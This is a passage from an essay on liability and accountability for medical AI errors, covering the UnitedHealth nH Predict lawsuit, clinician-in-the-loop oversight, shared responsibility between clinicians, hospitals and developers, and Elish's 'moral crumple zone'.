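The best-known lawsuit about AI and patient care is a class action against an insurer, not a malpractice case. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses the suit, which families of deceased patients brought against the American company UnitedHealth in 2023. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that physicians had approved, that UnitedHealth knew the algorithm was wrong 90% of the time, and that the company counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the program only guided its decisions.

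The case could help establish when a company is liable for a decision that it says people made, but it can't determine what a radiologist owes a patient after dismissing a warning. If the 90% figure comes from successful appeals, it applies only to a tiny and probably unusual group of patients, not to everyone the insurer refused.

### The case for one answerable clinician

People are more likely to check work when they expect to answer for it personally. In the Berlin experiments, people who shared a task checked as much as people working alone once they expected feedback on their own performance. If the hospital and the developer also had to answer for a scan result, a tired radiologist could assume that they had already vouched for it.

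The clinician also has knowledge that the others lack. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) divides the work of governing AI among regulators, hospitals and individual providers, and notes that much of it falls to the provider who is with the patient and presumably knows them. Medical Protection (2025) describes similar reasoning behind most current frameworks, in which a human signs off the output because humans bring judgement, context and accountability. A patient who has been harmed can also ask a named doctor for an explanation, whereas a developer may be on another continent and not know who the patient is.

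The weakness of this case is its assumption that the clinician can do the check. The doctors in Liu and Wu's experiment were no more accurate when told that they alone were responsible. In Duke Health's *Comment*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen list four conditions for effective oversight, none of which a doctor gains by signing: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene.

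### The case for sharing responsibility

Hospitals and developers control most of the conditions that determine whether the doctor's check can work. The developer chooses how readily the software raises a warning, and can change this in an update without the doctor knowing. The hospital decides how many scans she has to read in an hour. If neither pays for errors, both can save money by giving her more to check.

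Developers can also correct some faults with far less work. Suppose a flawed update makes software miss a certain kind of bleed at a hospital that scans 50,000 patients a year. If radiologists spent one extra minute on each scan to compensate, that would take about 830 hours a year. The developer could instead correct the fault once for every hospital.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes that developers be responsible for the software's intended use, documented limits and updates; hospitals for choosing, testing and monitoring it and for training staff; and clinicians for interpreting its output for each patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* has a similar list and says the parties must agree on it before anyone uses the tool. Lawton and colleagues call their version "clinician responsibility plus" because it holds other people responsible too, without excusing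 the clinician.

Sharing responsibility could bring back the problem that naming a responsible clinician is supposed to solve, as it may have done among the doctors whom Liu and Wu told to share responsibility equally with AI. A doctor who is told that half the responsibility belongs to someone else can wonder whether her half has been covered. Dividing responsibility by task avoids this, because she is told that reading the scan is entirely her job and that keeping the software accurate is entirely someone else's.

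Until the law changes, Lawton and colleagues want AI tools to give clinicians information, such as a risk score, but no recommendation. The specialists in their study also preferred this, but it may not protect clinicians much. In Bernstein's experiment, jurors judged the radiologist more harshly for disagreeing with an AI that reported a bleed but made no recommendation.

### The argument against relying on a "clinician in the loop"

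*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an article in *The BMJ*, describes a doctor who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable for delaying cancer treatment if the tool was right.

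American, European and international health authorities all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this moves responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors, and assumes that doctors already short of time and attention can reliably catch the errors of systems whose workings they can't see. In the *Lancet* article *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that time pressure and automation bias reduce many reviews to cursory approvals, which reassure people without protecting them. Healthcare in Europe's *Who is to blame for errors of medical AI?* reports a warning from American management researchers that expecting doctors to know exactly when to trust AI could increase burnout and even cause errors.

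The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of unfairness a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators thought a valve had closed because a light had gone out. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The nurse at UCSF was in a similar position when she took a successful scan as proof that 39 pills was the right dose.

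### Replies to the argument

Human review often works well enough to be worth keeping, as it did when the London arbitrators rejected most of the AI's mistaken recalls. That result is evidence against treating all such reviews as a formality, though it is consistent with Toro-Tobon's narrower claim that a clinician can't serve as a failsafe. The thyroid doctor could also ask a colleague to look, or repeat the scan in a few months, although both take time and prolong the patient's worry.

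Another reply is that doctors are indeed poor checkers and should therefore stop checking. Medical Economics reports the argument that once AI is reliably better than doctors at a task, adding a doctor tends to make the results worse. Proponents of this argument cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. The dermatologists who consulted CORA fit this pattern, since they would have scored higher by copying it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) makes a similar point about complex reasoning tasks, but acknowledges that such tests don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice.

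Removing the doctor would also remove the person who is usually blamed, so the hospital and the developer would have to answer for errors. But few people seem to want the doctor removed. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites a survey in which 92.3% of patients considered an endoscopist's oversight necessary. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports another in which 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI's recommendations. The physicians are defending their own role, but those arguing for less human involvement also have something to gain. They include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the chief executive of a health technology company.

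Elish's idea also fits some of the evidence better than the rest. The public in the Cambridge experiments held hospitals more responsible when AI was involved, so the technology didn't protect the institution from blame. AI doesn't always increase the blame on the doctor either. Mock jurors were a little more lenient towards a doctor who missed a bleed when the AI had missed it too, and considerably more lenient when they also knew the AI's error rate. Doctors are most likely to be blamed when they overrule a warning that later proves right, which helps to explain why two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would follow up flagged findings that they doubted.

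### Too little blame and blame in the wrong place

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when several people could act and each feels less obliged to because of the others. A moral crumple zone occurs when one person takes the blame for something she had little power to prevent. Giving a named person the task can help with diffusion, but it can make the crumple zone worse if she doesn't also get the means to do it.

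The same error can involve both. Before the man with the head injury went home, the emergency doctor may have relied on the radiologist, the radiologist on the software, and the hospital on the developer's tests. Afterwards, the complaint may name only the doctor who signed his discharge, even if the others contributed to the failure.

To judge whether this is fair, an investigator has to ask what each of them could have done with the information, time and authority they had that night. If the hospital had halved the time for reading each scan when it bought the software, disciplining the radiologist would leave the next patient with the same hurried reading. If she had enough time and closed the warning without looking at the scan, compensation from the developer wouldn't make her look at the next one.
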